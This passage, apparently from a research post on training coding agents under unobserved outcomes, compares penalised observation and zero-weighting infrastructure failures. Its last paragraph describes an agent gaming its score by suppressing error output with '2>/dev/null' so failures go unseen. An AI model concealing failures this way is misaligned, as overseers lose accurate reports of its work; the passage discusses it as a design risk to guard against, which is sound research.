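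The agent could instead accept a penalty to find out. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can push a button to see its rewards but is penalized for doing so. Once it has learned where the reward is, it no longer needs the button, because the reward stays in the same place. The contents of a build folder change, so the agent would have to keep checking them.

A milder option is to leave unknown outcomes out of training. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents by giving zero weight to runs that fail because of the sandbox or other infrastructure, so the agent isn't penalized for a crash it didn't cause. Doing the same for every unseen deletion would stop training from encouraging careless deletions, but it wouldn't teach the agent to look before deleting.

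Training on verdicts that ignore state could also reward concealment. If visible failures lower the score and unseen ones do not, an agent scores higher by adding `2>/dev/null` to a command likely to fail. A developer would therefore need to separate outcomes that the infrastructure lost from outcomes that the agent could have hidden, and assume failure only in the second case.
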